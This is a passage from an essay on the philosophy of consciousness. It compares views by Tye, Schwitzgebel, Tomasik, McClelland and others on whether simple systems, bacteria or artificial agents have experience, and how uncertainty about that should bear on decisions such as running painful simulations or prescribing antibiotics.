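Tye concludes that a bare element of experience, which he writes as "consciousness" with an asterisk, was present in matter from the start, so experience did not arise from something else. In his view, quarks and electrons have this element, which does not come in different kinds. A human experience has it and also represents something, as seeing red represents red. Because representation can be vague, it can be unclear what someone is experiencing, but Tye holds that the element itself is always definitely present or absent. *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness*, a Closer To Truth summary that he checked in May 2025, still attributes this view to him.

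Tye still needs to explain what the element is. He compares it with whatever makes a belief different from a desire. Believing that it will rain and wanting it to rain have the same content. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that the difference lay in the role each state plays. The belief makes you take an umbrella, and the desire might make you put off watering the garden. But Tye denies that his element is a role or that it represents anything. So we can learn from the comparison where the element belongs in his theory, but not what it is.

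Mendelovici and Bourget take Tye to mean that there is something it is like to be a quark, though nothing in particular. This has the same problem as Wilber's interiority, since a door can't be coloured without being some particular colour. Alternatively, the element may be an ingredient that isn't yet experience. Schwitzgebel quotes a passage from the book in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), where Tye says that quarks have the element but aren't conscious. In that case, we know only that the element turns into experience when combined with the right kind of representation. Like Goff, Tye thinks that physicists study only what particles do, so we can't expect to learn more from an experiment.

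Tye doesn't think thermostats or rocks are conscious. He says the element passes from particles to a larger system only when the system has states that work as global workspace theory describes. Similarly, a group of graceful dancers may not be graceful as a group, depending on how they are arranged. But a workspace also has blurred boundaries, so it is hard to see how the element could stay sharp when it passes to a larger system. Mendelovici and Bourget raise this problem, as does the reviewer of *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

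Tye answers with an analogy to a nightclub that admits only good-looking people. Someone who is borderline good-looking doesn't get in, so everybody is either inside or outside. In the same way, he says, the element passes to a system only when the system definitely has a workspace. But it can also be unclear whether someone is definitely good-looking. At a nightclub, a doorman decides such cases, but Tye doesn't say what decides them in a brain.

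In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, P.D. Magnus raises another difficulty. He imagines a box of electrons from deep space that lack the element. The box spills on him, and some of its electrons replace ones in his body. Losing one or two of the original electrons surely wouldn't end his experience, but it is unclear what would happen if he lost a thousand or all of them. Schwitzgebel replies that Tye could say a single particle with the element is enough, but finds this inelegant.

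Even if Tye can answer these objections, the element doesn't help us decide whether a simple system feels anything. On his view, the particles of every thermostat and every brain have it, so whether the six-unit network feels anything still depends on how strictly we define a workspace.

### Neither yes nor no

In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) starts from the same blurred limits and draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks experience has borderline cases, in which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that there is something it is like to be the system. Similarly, a man with thinning hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and counting his hairs wouldn't settle it. Faint experiences are not borderline cases, because they are definitely experiences.

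He argues by elimination. Either nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line separates the conscious from the rest, or there are borderline cases. He finds the first two options very hard to believe, and most panpsychists still have to say which combinations of particles are conscious. That leaves a sharp line or borderline cases.

Experience might begin at a sharp line, much as water turns to ice. But when water freezes, many of its properties change at about the same time, so you can stand a coin on it or cut a block out of it. People falling asleep or waking from an anaesthetic don't always change in so many ways at once, and neither do animals as we go from simpler to more complex species. If experience began suddenly while memory, attention and behaviour hardly changed, it would seem to make very little difference to anything.

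Alternatively, the line might separate having no experience from having the least possible amount, as owning one penny differs from owning nothing. Some creature should then have only that minimal amount. A lizard is a poor candidate because it can see a great deal, and if it has visual experience at all, it presumably experiences more than a single grey dot. The same is true of ants and snails. A better candidate is something like Chalmers's thermostat, whose supposed experience is a single "flash". Someone who believes the thermostat has this experience can accept that result, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to draw the line among animals.

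The usual objection to borderline cases of consciousness is that nobody can imagine one. When we try to imagine being a snail that is only borderline conscious, we imagine either some dim experience or none. Schwitzgebel replies that we can't expect to succeed, because imagining a state from the inside means imagining what it is like, and there is nothing a borderline state is definitely like. He compares this to looking through a filter that shows only definitely bald people. You would never see a borderline case through it, even if there were some.

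A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews offers a similar explanation, based on a remark by Nagel. We imagine a feeling from the inside by putting ourselves in a state that resembles it. If the feeling were borderline, our imitation would be borderline too, and we couldn't be sure we had imagined anything.

Tye says we can know just by thinking about experience that it has no borderline cases, as we know that nothing can be red and green all over, so he doesn't think our imagination is at fault. Schwitzgebel answers that people can use a concept successfully without understanding its limits. In 1500, someone might have thought that metals shade gradually from lead into gold, and that everything is either alive or not. Chemists now distinguish gold from lead by the number of protons in each atom, and biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive.

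Schwitzgebel's reply refutes the objection, but his positive argument assumes that experience depends on ordinary biological or functional processes, which come in degrees. He says he is addressing people who share this assumption. Goff doesn't share it, and treats the difficulty of conceiving borderline cases as a reason to accept panpsychism.

Schwitzgebel also doesn't say where the borderline cases are. He thinks they might include jellyfish, lizards or a human fetus, depending on which theory is right. They might also include some of a person's own perceptions. If an experimenter shows a picture for 200 milliseconds and then masks it, most people see it. At 30 milliseconds, they usually don't. At durations in between, people are often unsure, perhaps sometimes because there is no definite fact about whether they had a visual experience.

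In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel suggests that an artificial workspace could also be a borderline case if it broadcast information to only some of its system's other parts. We could make the six-unit network more like this by cutting the wire from the light store to the sound detector. If workspace theory is true and the intact network is conscious, the damaged one might be borderline. But if six units are far too few for consciousness, neither network is a borderline case, just as a man with no hair isn't a borderline case of baldness.

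### Is a rock a table?

Schwitzgebel thinks that the word "experience" picks out a real feature of the world, even if its edges are blurred. Brian Tomasik, who runs the website Reducing Suffering, thinks there is no such feature to discover. On his view, "consciousness" is a category that people use to sort minds, and asking whether a digital mind is really conscious is like asking whether a rock that people eat on is really a table.

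Suppose two friends have a picnic on a flat rock. One says it is a table because they are eating on it. The other says it is a rock. They agree about its height, its shape and where the sandwiches are, so neither has anything left to find out. Tomasik thinks the same is true of two people who fully understand a simple program and disagree about whether it is conscious.

The comparison fails for clear cases of experience. Whether the rock counts as a table depends partly on how people use it and what they call it, but whether a patient is in pain doesn't. A hospital could redefine "pain" to exclude anyone given a paralysing drug, but a paralysed patient who was awake during surgery would suffer just as much.

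Tomasik could reply that the patient is a clear case. Her brain does what ours do when we are in pain, so any sensible definition includes her, just as any sensible definition of "table" includes a dining table. His comparison with the rock is meant for borderline cases, where he thinks we can measure only how closely something resembles the clear ones. If experience is nothing more than certain physical processes, that seems right, and the comparison is fair. But someone who thinks a bacterium might be in pain whatever we call it believes there is still something to find out, and the rock only illustrates Tomasik's view without giving that person a reason to accept it.

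He gives a better reason when he discusses an opponent who points inwards and defines pain as *this*. We could define "electron" by pointing to one electron, because all electrons are alike. But no two minds are exactly alike, so anyone who points to a feeling has to say how similar another state must be to count. Schwitzgebel's definition by example reduces this problem for people, but not for bacteria.

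A word's past use can fail to settle whether it applies to a new case. In an example Schwitzgebel quotes, the philosopher David Papineau imagines people who have always used one word for whale oil. Traders then bring them a petroleum product that looks the same and burns just as well. The word applies to the new product if it meant anything with the right look and use, but not if it meant a substance that comes from whales. Nobody had needed to choose between these meanings before, so there may be no answer. "Experience" could be similar. In people, certain living tissue and certain patterns of signalling always occur together. A small program may have the signalling without the tissue, and our past use of the word may not settle which of the two matters.

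Schwitzgebel doubts this because he thinks the examples share one obvious feature and the word refers to that feature. In a 2022 paper, Jacy Reese Anthis goes further than Papineau and argues that phrases such as "what it is like" are too vague for the question "Is this entity conscious?" to have a precise answer. He thinks there is no answer to discover until someone makes the definition more exact.

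Carruthers has a different reason for denying that there is a fact about whether other animals have experiences. He thinks that each of us forms the concept of experience by attending to our own mental states. In people, he thinks, a state is either conscious or not. But nothing in a concept formed this way determines how closely an animal's brain has to resemble the human workspace for the concept to apply.

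Tomasik suggests defining a conscious emotion as a physical process that he cares about morally. He decides that a short computer program that stores an organism's pleasure as the word "infinity" doesn't contain infinite pleasure, because he doesn't care about it in that way. Most people would agree about the program, but they would say they don't care because it feels nothing, which can't be their reason under his definition. He partly avoids this difficulty by suggesting that we start with the brain processes involved in human suffering and decide which of their features matter. We could then find out whether an insect has those features, but we would still have to choose the features ourselves.

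### Not knowing

Another view is that there may be a fact about whether a system feels, but we can't find it out. McClelland takes this position on some artificial systems in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024). He starts from the principle that we should attribute or deny consciousness to machines only on scientific evidence.

1. We have no deep explanation of consciousness, meaning one that tells us why a state feels like something instead of nothing.
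2. Without a deep explanation, we can't justify a verdict on a machine that has every sign of consciousness we know of.
3. We therefore can't justify a verdict on such a machine.

McClelland uses workspace theory to support the second premise. Experiments on people may show that we consciously see something when our brains broadcast it. But this could be because broadcasting is always enough for experience, or because it is enough only in a living organism. Human evidence fits both equally well. It also provides some support for conclusions about other animals, but McClelland thinks it can't be extended to machines. He thinks we have no real evidence about machines, rather than evidence that is evenly balanced.

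This last claim seems too strong. Even a 10 per cent chance that an indicator means the same in a program as in an animal gives the indicator some weight. McClelland would have to say that we can't assign this a probability, or that any probability we assigned would be a guess. The second answer is plausible, but a guess is different from having no evidence.

His argument concerns hypothetical, sophisticated machines, and he thinks agnosticism about the AI of 2024 would be unnecessarily cautious. Even if we know little about machines, he could defend ruling those systems out because they lacked what most functional theories require and also weren't alive, so both sides of the dispute would rule them out. Much the same is true of a thermostat, but not of a bacterium or the six-unit network. The bacterium is alive but has no brain, while the network meets some loosely stated functional conditions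 but isn't alive. An agnostic might therefore be more certain about the thermostat than about either of them.

In *Consciousness, Machines, and Moral Status*, Shevlin predicts that if anyone settles the question, it will be the public rather than scientists. He doesn't expect experts to agree soon, because researchers often propose theories of consciousness but rarely refute one. Companies are also building AI companions, and he expects users' attachments to them to change what the public believes about machines.

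He may well be right about what people will come to believe. If Tomasik is right that we are choosing how to use a word, a lasting change in usage could settle the question, but if there is a fact to find, everyone could agree and still be wrong. Public opinion would also be a poor guide to simple systems, because people get attached to things that talk to them. They are more likely to sympathize with a chatbot than with a bacterium or Solms's agent with its three needs, whether or not any of these systems feels anything.

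### What to do in the meantime

Suppose a programmer plans to run Sanyal's simulated painful event a million times on a small agent. People who hold these views would give her different advice.

| View | What she can say about the agent | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| Experience is sharp | It feels something or it doesn't | Estimate the probability that it feels |
| Experience has borderline cases | It may be neither | Consider whether a borderline case deserves some protection |
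| The concept doesn't settle the matter | We know how it works, and nothing else remains to find out | Decide which processes deserve concern, and give reasons |
| We can't know | There may be a fact, but we can't justify a verdict | Look for precautions that don't depend on one |

Schwitzgebel doesn't say how much protection a borderline case deserves, and he leaves the moral status of animals for the reader to work out. "Neither definitely true nor definitely false" doesn't mean "half true", so being borderline isn't by itself a reason to give a case half the usual concern.

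If the programmer wrongly assumes that the agent feels no pain, she may cause a million painful episodes. If she wrongly assumes that it does feel pain, she may give up a useful experiment. This second mistake can also harm people and animals that do feel, if it takes money or care away from them.

A precaution is worth taking if

probability that the agent feels × harm if it does > cost of the precaution.

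Perhaps the programmer can get the same results without the painful event by working an extra hour. If she thinks that harming a feeling agent would be a thousand times as bad as losing the hour, she should do the extra work whenever the probability that the agent feels is above one in a thousand. McClelland thinks that whether experience feels good or bad matters most morally, and that we can know enough about this in machines to guide our decisions while remaining agnostic about consciousness. The programmer can partly follow his advice by leaving out whatever is supposed to be bad for the agent.

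The same formula leads to very strange advice when the probability is tiny and the number of systems is huge. Suppose that an antibiotic would save a patient's life and kill ten trillion (10<sup>13</sup>) bacteria. The doctor has to estimate the probability that bacteria feel and, if they do, how much one bacterium's death would matter compared with the patient's. She multiplies these two numbers by 10<sup>13</sup>.

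| Probability that bacteria feel | Importance of one bacterium's death, if they do | Expected cost, in patients' deaths |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10<sup>−5</sup> | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 1,000 |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10 |
| 10<sup>−7</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.1 |
| 10<sup>−8</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> | 0.001 |

The figures in the first two rows imply that she should let the patient die, while those in the last two imply that she should prescribe the antibiotic. No evidence about bacteria is precise enough to show which row is right.

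The calculation may also need to include the patient's own cells, about thirty trillion of them, which will die if the patient does. If bacteria feel, these cells may feel too, and since they outnumber the bacteria three to one, counting them would mean the doctor should prescribe the antibiotic after all. But bacteria would also multiply in the dead body, and we don't know whether a bacterium's life would be pleasant or unpleasant on the whole. Each of these considerations could reverse the answer, and the doctor has no good way to estimate any of them.

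In *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue that on many views of consciousness, the number of conscious subjects in a system needn't be a definite whole number. There might be no fact about whether a system contains one subject or seventeen. If so, the doctor can't assume that ten trillion bacteria would mean ten trillion subjects, even if bacteria have experience.

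Small probabilities can matter. Insurers multiply a small chance of fire by a large number of houses, which works because they have records of how often houses burn down and because houses mostly burn separately, so the losses come close to the average. With bacteria, probably either nearly all of them feel something or none do, so a one-in-a-million chance that bacteria feel doesn't mean that one bacterium in a million does. Nobody has records from which to estimate that chance, either. A doctor who knows that her patient can suffer shouldn't withhold an antibiotic because of a probability that she could just as reasonably have set ten thousand times lower.
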